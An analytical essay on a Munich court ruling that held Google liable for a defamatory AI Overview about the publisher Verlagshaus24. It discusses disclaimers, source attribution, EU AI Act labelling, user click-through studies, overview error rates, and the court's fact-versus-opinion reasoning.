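A February 2026 Guardian investigation of health questions may explain how Google could have a disclaimer while the Munich judges found none in the overview. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, users saw no warning when the medical answer first appeared. They had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find a line, in smaller and lighter type, advising them to consult a professional and adding that "AI responses may include mistakes". Google did not deny this, but said that overviews often recommend seeing a doctor in the text itself. The investigation concerned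 medical advice, so it does not show that a similar line was hidden under the overviews about Verlagshaus24.

### How the headlines went further than the judgment

Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reported that the court found a disclaimer "cautioning users to independently verify information provided by the overview" insufficient. Paragraph 43 contains no such disclaimer. The court was responding to an argument by Google's lawyers about what users know, which it found insufficient.

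PPC Land evidently worked from the text of the judgment, but under the heading "Why the disclaimer was not enough", it reports that Google argued the AI label should be enough to warn users of possible errors. The judgment does not record this argument. Elsewhere in the article, PPC Land correctly reports that the overview contained no cues suggesting it might be unreliable.

Other reports were more accurate. Connor wrote that the reader had no indication of any unreliability, which matches the court's finding. PC Gamer described Google's argument and the court's rejection of it without misreporting the argument as a notice on the page. The editors' headnotes in the Bavarian database do not mention disclaimers.

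"Information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted" sounds like the small print under a chatbot, so someone who reads it in a short English summary could well mistake it for words that users had seen on their screens.

Links, an AI label and general public awareness did not protect Google, and a routine line of small print probably would not have done so either. But the ruling gives no basis for claiming that a disclaimer can never help. The judges treated the missing notice as part of the reason why users had no cause to check, so they would have to argue that step again in a case with a clear notice. They might well reach the same result, because courts often mention facts that strengthen a conclusion but are not necessary for it.

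### Why a notice to users may not bind the person defamed

A disclaimer of responsibility may have some effect between a company and its users, who can read the terms and decide whether to use the service. As the defamed party, Verlagshaus24 was in a different position because it had not agreed to anything and was not the one reading the overview. The damage came from what its customers might believe. If Google could remove the publishers' rights by telling those customers that it accepted no liability, Google and the customers would in effect have settled the publishers' claim without them.

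The lawyer Strunk (2004) argued in *Über den (Un)-Sinn von Disclaimern* ("On the Sense and Nonsense of Disclaimers"), an article about websites written long before AI search, that a general statement refusing all liability does not make unlawful conduct irrelevant, least of all towards the injured person.

A notice can still matter by changing how readers understand the text. Under paragraph 51 of the Munich judgment, a court has to establish how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand a statement, looking first at the wording but also at the context and the recognisable circumstances. A visible warning is one of those circumstances. If it stops readers from taking the text as an accusation, there may be no injury. A court would therefore have to ask whether the overview, read together with the warning, still accused the publishers of running a scam, rather than whether Google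 refused liability.

#### The Hamburg decision that many websites misread

German website operators have long tried to protect themselves with general disclaimers. Many of them cite a judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court of 12 May 1998, case number 312 O 85/98. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's teaching sheet on the law of links, *Arbeitsblatt Linkrecht* (2006), the case followed an earlier lawsuit between the same parties. The defendant had put links on his homepage to material about the claimant, including a page that named him "village idiot of the month". When the claimant sought damages, the defendant replied that he had only opened a "market of opinions" and that a clause on his site disclaimed responsibility.

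The court found against him. It held that people who link to someone else's site adopt its content unless they distance themselves from it sufficiently. Stating that the other site's author is responsible is not enough.

According to Strunk, countless websites then put up a standard text that cites the Hamburg judgment and declares that the operator distances itself from the content of all linked pages. The judgment had rejected a blanket clause of this kind, but webmasters copied the clause as the recommended remedy. Strunk suspects that none of them had read the decision, although some linked to its full text. The formula is still in use. Heidelberg University's *Linking to other webpages*, a notice on the site of its sports programme, cites the Hamburg ruling and distances the university from every page it links to.

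People now cite the Munich ruling against disclaimers, although the court found no warning in the text it had to judge. This misreading is milder than that of the Hamburg ruling, which people cited in favour of disclaimers although the court had found the disclaimer before it inadequate.

The Hamburg decision is a limited precedent. It concerned hand-picked links on a private homepage, and Strunk stresses that the defendant knew what the linked pages contained. In 2018 the BGH treated search engines far more leniently. The lasting principle from Hamburg is that a blanket clause cannot override what an operator visibly does. Oster and Busch draw the same conclusion from later case law on terms of use.

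#### What counts as genuine distancing

According to Strunk, anyone who links to questionable content must distance themselves from it very clearly and, above all, with reference to the specific link. A blanket sentence in the legal notice is neither clear enough nor tied to a specific link. He also finds it contradictory to distance oneself from links one has chosen to recommend to readers.

Distancing can work, however. The Humboldt sheet quotes a July 1999 decision of the Potsdam Regional Court about an internet competition on right-wing extremism, racism and xenophobia. Participants could publish their views on a page the organiser provided. The court held that the organiser was not liable for these contributions if it distanced itself from them clearly, seriously and more than once.

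Both cases are hard to apply to an AI Overview, mainly because the words in them came from somebody else. The Potsdam organiser could reject a participant's opinion and still run the competition. Google would have to distance itself from a text that its own system had composed, placed above all other results and begun with "Yes". If a general disclaimer already looks odd when a site has only chosen a link, it looks odder when the site has written the text itself.

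Strunk warns that operators who announce that their links may lead to illegal content show that they are aware of the problem, and may find it harder to claim later that they could not have foreseen it. This would hardly matter for an injunction like the one in Munich, because an interferer is liable without fault. It could matter in a claim for damages, where an admission that overviews "will" make mistakes might help the claimant. But Strunk thinks disclaimers can still show users which content the operator regards as its own, and may help the operator in a dispute by making clear how it wants its content to be understood.

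### Three kinds of notice

None of the following versions was before the Munich court. Its reasons nevertheless give some indication of how each would have fared.

#### A small general notice

If Google had printed "AI responses may include mistakes" directly under the overview, the judges could not have written that the text contained no hint of unreliability, but little else would probably have changed. The disclaimer would only have told readers what Google said they already knew. The court was willing to assume that they knew it and still held Google liable.

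The disclaimer would also be the same under every answer, true or false, so a reader of the overview about Verlagshaus24 could not have learned from it to doubt the invented connection with another company in particular. It would fall well short of the specific distancing that Strunk describes.

The position of the notice would matter too. A line behind "Show more" resembles a correction on the inside pages, which the front-page doctrine addresses directly. A line immediately below the answer is a harder case, because even a hurried reader might see it. The judgment gives no guidance on how large or how close a notice would have to be. An appeal court that took the phrase "no reason to check" seriously could hold that a visible line gives readers a reason to check.

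#### A prominent warning inside the answer

Less of the court's reasoning would apply if a warning appeared in normal type at the top of the answer. Readers would have an obvious reason to check the answer, and the comparison with a self-contained headline would weaken because the warning would be part of the headline. A judge in the US state of Georgia gave weight to roughly this sort of warning when ruling for OpenAI in a defamation case.

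German law would still present obstacles. A party remains liable for a statement that others could disprove, whether or not it encouraged them to do so. If the warning stood above the same text, readers would see it followed by "Yes" and five features of a scam, and some would remember only the scam. Under paragraph 80 of the ruling, Google had to make it credible that the seriously damaging factual claims were true. The judges noted there that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked these claims in any way. A warning that nobody has verified the text would only confirm this.

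Google could go further and make the accusation itself tentative, for example by saying that the shop is possibly connected with a company that lawyers have warned about. In paragraph 55, the court cited the Federal Constitutional Court's principle that a conclusion generally counts as an opinion if the average reader recognises it as conjecture. Opinions have more protection than false statements of fact. But the Munich court also classified the central accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, and still banned it because the supporting facts were untrue. A conjecture about a connection with no basis in any source would face the same problem.

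A warning would be most useful if it were specific enough to remove the accusation. The later overviews came close, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company. But Google would then be protected mainly because it had stopped making the false claim, rather than because it had added a disclaimer.

#### An answer that names its sources

In the third version, the overview attributes each claim to a source, for example "according to this law firm, customers received unexpected bills" or "according to a reviewer on that portal, nobody answered the telephone." This version would help Google the most, though not in the case it lost.

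The law firm's article did not mention the publishers. If the AI Overview had read "According to the law firm, Verlagshaus24 sends unexpected bills", it would therefore have been false about both the shop and the law firm. The court's objection that the claim appeared on none of the linked pages would still have applied. Naming the law firm as the source would also have harmed the publishers more, because people take a warning from lawyers more seriously than one from a search engine.

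If the source really makes the claim, the overview no longer goes beyond its sources in substance, the gap in protection largely closes, and the call for restraint becomes relevant again. An exact quotation attributed by name might also fall outside the court's reasoning in paragraph 81, which relied on Google's rewording of customers' complaints.

Oster and Busch's exception for marked quotations supports this, as does SKW Schwarz's question of whether the output is understood as the provider's own statement. An answer made up of marked quotations looks more like a list of snippets than a verdict.

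But Google could still be liable for an accusation it attributes to a source. The order forbids Google to make or spread the accusations, and repeating a rumour still spreads it, even with the source named. The Hamburg court rejected the argument that responsibility lay with the named author. An overview that accurately quotes three angry reviews out of several hundred can also leave a false impression, even if it contains no false sentence. The Munich court did not say whether Google would be a direct interferer in such a case, or whether the lenient rules for search results would apply again.

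### The duty to label AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires certain providers and users of AI systems to disclose that AI is involved. Among other things, providers must ensure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must mark generated text, images and sound in machine-readable form. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, about two months after the Munich judgment. An operator might hope that labelling its output as the law requires also protects it from liability for that output.

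The Munich court did not discuss Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but it took the view that the Act does not affect remedies under national law. Complying with the Act's transparency duties is therefore unlikely to protect a company from liability. Under Recital 137, too, compliance with those duties should not be taken as a sign that the output is lawful.

A label under Article 50 identifies the origin of a text, so it does not address the publishers' complaint that the text was false. A mark that only machines can read could not warn people reading the overview. Google's existing visible label, "Übersicht mit KI", may even have hurt its position slightly, because it presented the text as the work of an AI on Google's own page. That is difficult to reconcile with the claim that Google was merely displaying what other people had written.

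## Whether users heed disclaimers and check sources

The Munich judges cited no studies when they wrote that users generally had no reason to check the overview. After the judgment, Google repeated in its June statement to The Decoder that "people can dig deeper and verify". Most of the available evidence, largely from the United States, suggests that very few people do so by opening the sources an overview cites.

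### How often people open the cited sources

The best-known figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a July 2025 analysis by the American pollster Pew Research Center. It used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18 percent) produced an AI Overview. On pages with an overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without one, they clicked on a result in 15 percent of visits.

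If 10,000 people saw a false overview about a company and behaved like Pew's panel, this is what they would do next:

| Next step | Share of visits | Out of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Open a source cited in the overview | 1% | 100 |
| Open an ordinary search result | 8% | 800 |
| Stop browsing | 26% | 2,600 |
| Search Google again or go to some other site | about 65% | about 6,500 |

Even among the 100 who opened a source, some would miss the mistake. In the Verlagshaus24 case, readers could detect it only by noticing what the linked article left out.

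The 1 percent figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew did not see the pages its panel had seen, so it reran the searches in April and compared people's next step with at most three cited links per overview. It could therefore have miscategorized clicks on a fourth source, or on one that was no longer cited in April. Google objected more broadly, accusing Pew of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

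Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the same Pew data to test whether the gap in clicks on ordinary results arises because overviews appear mostly on quick factual questions, where people click less anyway. The gap remained after they adjusted statistically for each person's habits and for the length and form of the query. They add that these observational data cannot prove that the overviews caused it.

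Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide stronger evidence from a field experiment. They had 1,065 American desktop users install a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. For 374 users, chosen at random, the extension silently removed every AI Overview, while 396 saw Google as usual. The rest got AI Mode, and many of them dropped out. On searches where Google produced an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Of these searches, 72 percent ended without an outside click when the overview was shown, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. A June revision of the paper barely changed these figures. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, so the overview very likely caused the difference.

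The experiment also gives a second estimate of how often people open cited sources. Agarwal and Sen write on the website ProMarket that links inside overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks. If they mean clicks on pages with an overview, that is about three clicks per hundred such searches, or 300 people in the example. If they mean all clicks in the experiment, it is closer to ten per hundred, or 1,000 people. Both figures are well above Pew's, but at least nine out of ten people would still not have opened a source.

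Google's lawyers had also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. Agarwal and Sen asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who answered 4 or more clicked less than the others when an overview was present. But even the less trusting participants made about 0.19 fewer clicks per search when they saw an overview than when the extension hid it.

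*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a much smaller study, found no clear effect on clicks. Its 30 participants used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. They clicked on an average of 3.83 results with the summaries and 4.67 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily have missed a real effect. It may also matter that people looking for academic papers need the papers themselves, whereas a customer checking whether a shop is honest may be satisfied with a one-sentence answer.

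### What people say they do

People's own accounts in surveys are more reassuring. In autumn 2025, the German digital industry association Bitkom commissioned a telephone survey of 1,156 people in Germany, including 1,030 internet users. According to AIDAQ's *Internet search is changing*, 57 percent of those who search with AI said they check its answers before using them, and 42 percent said they had received wrong or invented information.

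In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey of news habits, 42 percent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original sources, Press Gazette reports. The share ranges from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea. Among chatbot users who do click through, 44 percent do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder, so clicking on a source does not necessarily mean that a user is checking the answer.

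These answers do not directly contradict the browsing data. The surveys covered other people and mostly other products, and someone can check an answer without opening its sources, such as by running another search. Pew would have counted that person among the 65 percent. Still, the gap between 57 percent and 1 percent is large, and people tend to overstate habits they think they should have. The browsing records are better evidence of what users actually do.

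### Where Google puts its notice

The Decoder writes that Google puts the line "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI-generated search response. The "Show more" button that hid this line in the Guardian's health searches also appears in searches on other topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected thousands of overviews on many topics and had to program their software to press "Show more" each time, because Google cuts off long summaries by default.

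Few people may expand a long overview. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, participants initially saw only the first four lines of each summary and rarely expanded it. That study used a different search engine, but if Google's users behave similarly, most of them would see the opening of a long overview and miss a notice at its end. The first overview about Verlagshaus24 opened with "Yes", followed by the accusation. Short overviews pose less of a problem, and half of those that Pew collected in 2025 had 67 words or fewer, but the two Munich texts were longer.

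The sources can be hidden in the same way. Chapekis and colleagues note that a desktop page highlighted up to three of them beside the overview, while a phone might show none until the user clicked "Show more". Google's argument that users see the links next to the text is therefore stronger for desktops than for phones.

Some people may not notice that they are reading an AI's answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey in which 65 percent of US adults said they see such summaries at least sometimes, but 13 percent weren't sure how often they do.

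Google also relies on cautions within the answers. When the Guardian criticised health answers in January 2026, Google replied, according to Search Engine Journal, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google nevertheless removed overviews from some medical searches that month. The British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but said the wider problem of AI Overviews on health remained.

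Cautions within the text are also less common than Google's reply implies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical overviews, cites earlier research in which the vast majority of AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. Advice to consult an expert also protects a patient better than it protects a company described in an overview. The first overview about Verlagshaus24 recommended consulting a specialised lawyer to take action against the shop.

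### Whether a warning changes what people believe

Even if users did see a notice, it might have little effect. The larger of two experiments from 2026 tested labels on sycophantic chatbots, which tend to tell users what they want to hear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reported a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people in four groups. One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner said that the chatbot was an AI, the second that it was sycophantic, and the third that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have.

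The plain AI label made no detectable difference to how people saw the chatbot. On every measure, the labelled and unlabelled groups differed by less than 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest meaningful effect. The stronger labels did lower people's opinion of the chatbot, including of its objectivity. The most explicit one reduced its perceived quality by 0.14 standard deviations, which is still small. Even these labels had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

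The label "Übersicht mit KI" resembles the plain version, so this null result suggests that Google's label did little to make readers cautious. Google's line about mistakes is stronger than the plain label but less specific than the other two, and the experiment did not test anything like it.

A warning might make readers think less of the AI without making them disregard its accusation, which could matter in court. But this is an extrapolation from advice given by a chatbot in conversation, and people may more readily discount a factual claim they read about a shop.

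The other experiment provides only weak evidence. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student's exploratory study, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, with either no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.12 without a disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold one, and placement had no statistically significant effect.

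Participants reported a moderate influence (3.12) from a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question can hardly have measured what it was meant to measure. The paragraphs about AI were also general information, not answers to a search. One participant in Todkar's study said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and trusted the information more as a result. This effect is worth testing properly, because if many readers react like that, a modest line about possible mistakes could make a false accusation more believable.

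Neither experiment put a warning on a search page and counted how many people then opened a source. That test would be the most useful one for the Munich question, and it would not be hard to run. Agarwal and Sen's extension could remove an overview without most users noticing, so a similar extension could presumably add a warning above it.

### How often overviews are wrong

The harm from people not checking sources depends on how often AI Overviews contain errors. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how Oumi arrived at its 91 percent accuracy figure. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, into Google Search. It did this in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in early 2026, when Gemini 3 did. One AI model judged whether each answer was right, and another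 judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3. About 9 percent gave a wrong answer, 52 percent gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the cited passages did not support, and 39 percent were both right and fully supported. The cited passages supported 67 percent of individual claims.

The Decoder applied the often quoted 56 percent to the correct answers, but the figure appears to come from a comparison of only 158 questions that Oumi could assess with both models. There, 56 percent of all Gemini 3 overviews were correct but contained an unsupported claim, up from 37 percent with Gemini 2. In the larger set, 57 percent of the correct answers contained an unsupported claim, so the quoted figure is nearly right, but only by coincidence. An overview is counted even if its sources support the answer itself and only one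 side remark is unsupported.

Google told the press that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers a version it has checked itself, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That addresses the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for.

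Webb acknowledges that Oumi compared the overviews with the specific passages that Google's links pointed to, and that Gemini may have used other parts of those pages. Some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported may therefore have been supported elsewhere on the same page.

The newer study by Xu and colleagues partly avoids both problems. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and got 7,583 overviews. They had an AI model compare 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages. It found 11.0 percent unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. For 7.0 percent of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages contradicted each other. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

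Even the 11 percent may be too high, because the researchers could not include social media posts and videos. If those had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them.

The use of full pages probably explains part of the difference from Oumi's results. Easier searches may explain another part, since more than half of the searches in the newer study were about sports. The two studies also measured different things. Oumi checked whether the main answer was true, whereas Xu and colleagues checked only whether the overview was faithful to its sources. An overview that accurately repeated a dishonest review would pass their test, and one that added a true fact missing from its sources would fail. The accusation about telephone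 calls to Verlagshaus24's customers would also have failed.

### What the figures can say about the Munich case

According to The Decoder, the click studies support the court's reasoning. They support the court's description of how people behave, but people can fail to check sources even when they have a good reason to. A missing click also doesn't show that someone believed the overview. Some of the 9,900 people in the example would have ignored it, and others would have known the shop well enough to disbelieve it.

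Pew also observed people in the United States, as did Agarwal and Sen, who looked only at desktop use. Xu and colleagues ran their searches from Virginia. The Bitkom survey covers Germans but relies on what they say about themselves. For half of Germans to check sources, they would have to open them roughly fifty times as often as the Americans in Pew's study, and nothing suggests that they do. But the German rate could well be several times higher or lower than the American one.

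None of these studies looked separately at searches about a company's reputation. Trending searches tend to be about match results and celebrities rather than a mid-sized publisher in Munich, and SimpleQA consists of factual questions with one correct answer. A 9 percent error rate on such questions doesn't mean that 9 percent of overviews about companies are defamatory. The rate may be lower for well-known firms, which have plenty written about them, and higher for small ones whose names resemble someone else's.

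It is a little surprising that Google produced an overview for this search, because the query was only two nouns and American studies rarely found overviews on such short searches. Pew Research Center found them on only 8 percent of searches with one or two words, and Xu and colleagues on 3.4 percent of two-word searches, whereas most searches phrased as questions produced one. Yet the publishers recorded overviews on three different days. Perhaps Google's system treats a shop's name together with the word for a scam as a question, which would fit an answer that begins with "Yes".

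The later version of Agarwal and Sen's paper separates searches by purpose, as PPC Land reports. Overviews clearly reduced clicks when people wanted information but had no detectable effect when people were only trying to reach a particular website. A customer who types the shop's name to buy a magazine is trying to reach a website, and may go straight to the shop whatever the overview contains. If the customer accepts Google's suggestion of "Betrugsmasche", the search becomes a request for information.

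It is unclear what such a customer does next. Someone about to spend money has more reason to check than someone who wants to know last night's score, and might read several pages before deciding. But the customer could also easily buy the magazine somewhere else without checking anything. In Pew's data, that would look like any other visit in which the user left Google for a different site.

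## How the court judged each disputed statement

Google's responsibility for the overviews did not by itself make them unlawful, so the Munich judges had to examine each disputed statement. The court banned eight of the ten statements the publishing house challenged and seven of the nine GeraMond challenged.

### Facts, opinions and mixtures

The judges first worked out what each statement meant to a reasonable reader and then classified it as fact or opinion (paragraphs 51 to 55). A statement is factual if evidence can show whether it is accurate. For example, whether a shop answers its telephone is a question of fact because someone can call and check. An opinion expresses the speaker's attitude, which others can share or reject but not disprove.

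The outcome of a dispute over a damaging factual claim depends largely on whether the claim is true. The law gives opinions more protection, even exaggerated or unfounded ones. A critic may call someone's conduct criminal even if no court would agree, as long as the criticism is more than mere abuse. But a court must still weigh an opinion against the company's personality right.

Many statements mix fact and opinion. "Dubious business practices" is a judgment, but it also implies that something happened, and a court can treat it as factual if readers picture concrete events behind it. If separating fact from judgment would distort the meaning, and the judgment dominates, the whole statement counts as an opinion. According to lecture notes from the University of Greifswald, German courts tend to assume an opinion when in doubt. Two of the banned statements counted as opinions, even though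 opinions get more protection than factual claims.

| Statement about the publisher | Class | Who had to make truth or falsity credible | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs scams or dubious business practices | Opinion | Not stated | Publishers' sworn statement contradicted the connection behind the accusation | Banned for both publishers |
| Is connected with the other companies | Fact | Not stated | Same sworn statement; no substantive reply from Google | Banned for both |
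| Lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Not stated | Google's reviews described poor service, not unwitting subscriptions | Banned for both |
| Bills customers after invented telephone calls | Fact | Not stated | The cited article was about someone else; Google offered nothing further | Banned for the publishing house; GeraMond had not asked |
| Demands payment again from customers who have paid | Fact | Google | Forum complaints about unjustified reminders | Banned for both |
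| Changes names and web addresses to avoid identification | Fact | Google | Forum complaints about changed names and addresses | Banned for both |
| Does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Fact | Google | Reviews about subscriptions paid for but not fulfilled | Banned for both |
| Cannot be reached by telephone and ignores written enquiries | Fact | Google | Complaints about customer service | Banned for both |
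| Works with a debt collector | Fact | Publishers | None; the sworn statement did not cover it | Not banned |
| Sells subscriptions in a dubious way and runs debt collection | At most an opinion formed by readers | Not relevant | The court found the statement in neither overview | Not banned |

### Who had to prove what

The publishers' main evidence was the sworn statement, which covered the alleged connection with the other companies. The published German text leaves out who gave the statement, but the English translation, Munich Regional Court I, attributes it to the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers.

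For the four accusations about payment, names, content and availability, the publishers had no comparable evidence. They won because the court put the burden of proof on Google (paragraph 80). The judges took this rule from the defamation provisions in sections 186 and 187 of the German Criminal Code. Under section 186, spreading a damaging factual claim is an offence unless the claim is demonstrably true, and civil courts assign the burden of proof the same way. Without this rule, the publisher would have had to prove that it never ignored a letter, which is nearly impossible.

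The court applied this burden to only some of the factual claims. It decided the connection with the other companies on the publishers' own evidence. For the telephone calls, it noted only that the cited article concerned someone else and that Google had submitted nothing about whether the accusation was true. PPC Land, by contrast, describes the burden as covering all the factual claims, including the connection.

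The court treated the claims that Verlagshaus24 left calls unanswered and subscriptions locked as untrue for the purposes of these proceedings because Google had not made them credible. It did not find that the shop answers every call or unlocks every subscription. Customers may have had these problems, and Google could try to show this in a full lawsuit with witnesses.

The court also had to interpret the accusation about telephone calls. The second overview referred to calls that many people could not remember, while the publishers wanted to ban the claim that their shop relied on calls that had never happened. The judges held in paragraph 75 that readers could plausibly take the text to mean that the calls had not taken place, or at least had not gone as described.

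### Why the court could ban an opinion

The first overview's opening accusation was partly factual, because saying that a firm is "known for" dubious practices implies that a fairly large group of people knows about them. But the judges found that the value judgment outweighed the factual claim, and they treated the whole sentence as an opinion (paragraph 57). They therefore did not separately examine whether many customers distrusted the shop. Google's collection of bad reviews might have helped its case most on that question.

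The court then weighed the two sides. The accusation hit the publishers' core business, selling books and magazines, and it rested mainly on subscription traps that the overview linked to the other companies. The sworn statement removed that connection. In paragraph 59, the court relied on a 2022 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that it matters whether a value judgment follows from true supporting facts or has no factual basis.

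Google could cite a recent precedent that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 2021 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote that the founders of a sports betting company had gone to the limits of the law and beyond. The same Munich chamber banned the sentence in 2022. The higher regional court upheld the ban in OLG München's *Äußerung eines Nachrichtenmagazins* (2023), reasoning that the magazine had presented its verdict as the result of investigative work although the verdict had no objective basis. On 10 March 2026, eleven weeks before the Google judgment, the Federal Court of Justice overturned both decisions in BGH (2026). It objected that, under the lower courts' approach, speakers would have to justify their opinions and courts would then test the justifications. The constitution also protects opinions that are wrong or given without reasons.

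The Munich judges answered in paragraph 64 that Google's case was different because the overview gave untrue reasons, rather than no reasons. The distinction is sound. The founders in the magazine case no longer contested the article's account of events, so readers had a basis for deciding whether they agreed with its verdict. Readers of the overview could not judge the publisher fairly, because the alleged partners had no connection to the publisher.

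Oddly, Google might have been safer if it had called Verlagshaus24 dubious without explaining why, because the publishers would have had less to disprove.

The court's use of the 2022 decision is easier to challenge. The BGH cited the relevant passage only as a contrast, for claims about what goes on in someone's mind that come close to value judgments. Google can argue that the passage does not apply to an ordinary assessment of a business. But this argument would probably not protect the scam accusation, because German courts also consider the truth of the factual part when they weigh a mixed statement, unless that part has too little substance to matter. Here the factual part, a connection with two named companies, is quite specific.

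The ban on the subscription-trap claim looks weaker. In paragraph 72, the judges wrote that supporting facts were *lacking*, which sounds much like the reasoning the Federal Court of Justice had just rejected. They also referred back to the false connection, and an appeal court may find that enough. It could also reclassify the claim as factual, because witnesses could testify about whether the publisher got customers to take out paid subscriptions without knowing it, as the banned version alleges. Google would then presumably have to make the claim's truth credible, and on the evidence so far it would still lose.

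According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I (2025), an earlier case from the same chamber, freedom of expression usually protects a harsh opinion if the speaker discloses a sound factual basis for it and the other side cannot credibly show that this basis is false. An overview that based its criticism of a shop on, for example, a published court judgment against it would be much easier to defend than the one about Verlagshaus24.

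### Why customer reviews did not help Google

Google submitted negative reviews from several portals, in which customers complained about unfriendly service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Google said that the publisher always answered these reviews with the same standard reply. Forum users had complained about unjustified reminders, debt collection, late deliveries and changes of name (paragraph 16).

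The court first objected that most of this material did not match the accusations. In paragraph 72 of LG München I, the judges distinguished between customers who were unhappy with a subscription and customers who did not know they had one. The reviews described the first kind. Turning "my magazine never came" into "subscription trap" therefore changes the complaint. The reviews also contained no reliable evidence of a connection with the other companies (paragraph 62).

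Where the complaints did match, the judges considered them too weak as evidence. The reviewers were unknown, and portals do not normally check what people post until somebody reports a violation. EU law allows this, but it means that a review's presence on a portal is little evidence that it is true. Google also could not argue that it had merely linked to the reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

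Suppose a customer writes that she rang three times in December and nobody answered. This may be true, and she could swear to it. From several such posts, a model produces the general statement that the firm is hardly reachable by telephone. Google cannot easily turn her post into evidence, because it has never spoken to her and may not know her name. It could have looked for witnesses or had somebody ring the shop, but no search company will do that for every small firm it summarises.

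This is probably the most demanding part of the judgment for AI summaries of doubtful sources, because a court can ban even a faithful summary of a seriously damaging factual claim if the claim is unproven. The judges remarked on the lack of a check, so some kind of check might have counted in Google's favour, but they did not say what it would have to involve.

The rule has a drawback for users, because a summary without unproven complaints would also lack some true warnings, and reviews may be almost the only evidence about a small shop. The reviews would still appear in the ordinary search results, where readers can see who is complaining and about what. On balance, the court's approach seems justified for a text like this one, which presented complaints as established features of a scam.

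### Does an opinion count for less if a machine produced it?

The judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human critic's when they assessed the scam accusation. They accepted in paragraph 63 that a foreign company can in principle rely on this freedom. But they reasoned that an AI had generated most of the opinion at issue, so it was the result of an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. They also considered offering AI search to be mainly a commercial activity, and at most secondarily a way of taking part in public debate.

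There is a good argument for this. In its March decision, the BGH tied the protection of opinions to the speaker's personal position and wrote that everyone should be free to say what they think. No one at Google had formed an opinion about Verlagshaus24. Google had also told the court that it took no responsibility for the content, which makes it awkward for the company to claim a protection meant for people defending their own beliefs.

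The court's position is also a little awkward. It treated the text as Google's own statement but gave it less protection because the text did not express a conviction of Google's. These findings are compatible, since a company can be responsible for what its product does without believing what the product's text states. Still, they leave Google with the full liability of a speaker and only part of a speaker's protection.

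The main obstacle is a 2020 decision by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). According to the court's summary of the facts, the review portal Yelp used software to classify users' reviews as "recommended" or "not currently recommended", without manual control. A fitness studio operator complained that the selection gave a distorted picture of her business, but she lost, according to *Challenging automated filtering systems*. Mondaq's *Update On Rating Portals* (2020) reports that the court considered the classification protected by the freedoms of occupation and opinion, even though software carried it out.

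The Munich judges cited a parallel decision from the same day, with largely the same content, but only on jurisdiction (paragraph 21). They did not discuss what it meant for machine-made opinions. The omission is striking because the March 2026 judgment relies at least in part on the Yelp case, which was about automatic sorting, for the principle that everyone is free to say what they think, and that principle seems to require a speaker who can think.

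The cases do differ, because Yelp's software applied the company's general view of which reviews were useful, whereas the accusation against Verlagshaus24 did not follow from any comparable Google policy. This difference could justify paragraph 63, but the court would have had to say so, and Google could reply that it also designs its systems to select and evaluate information.

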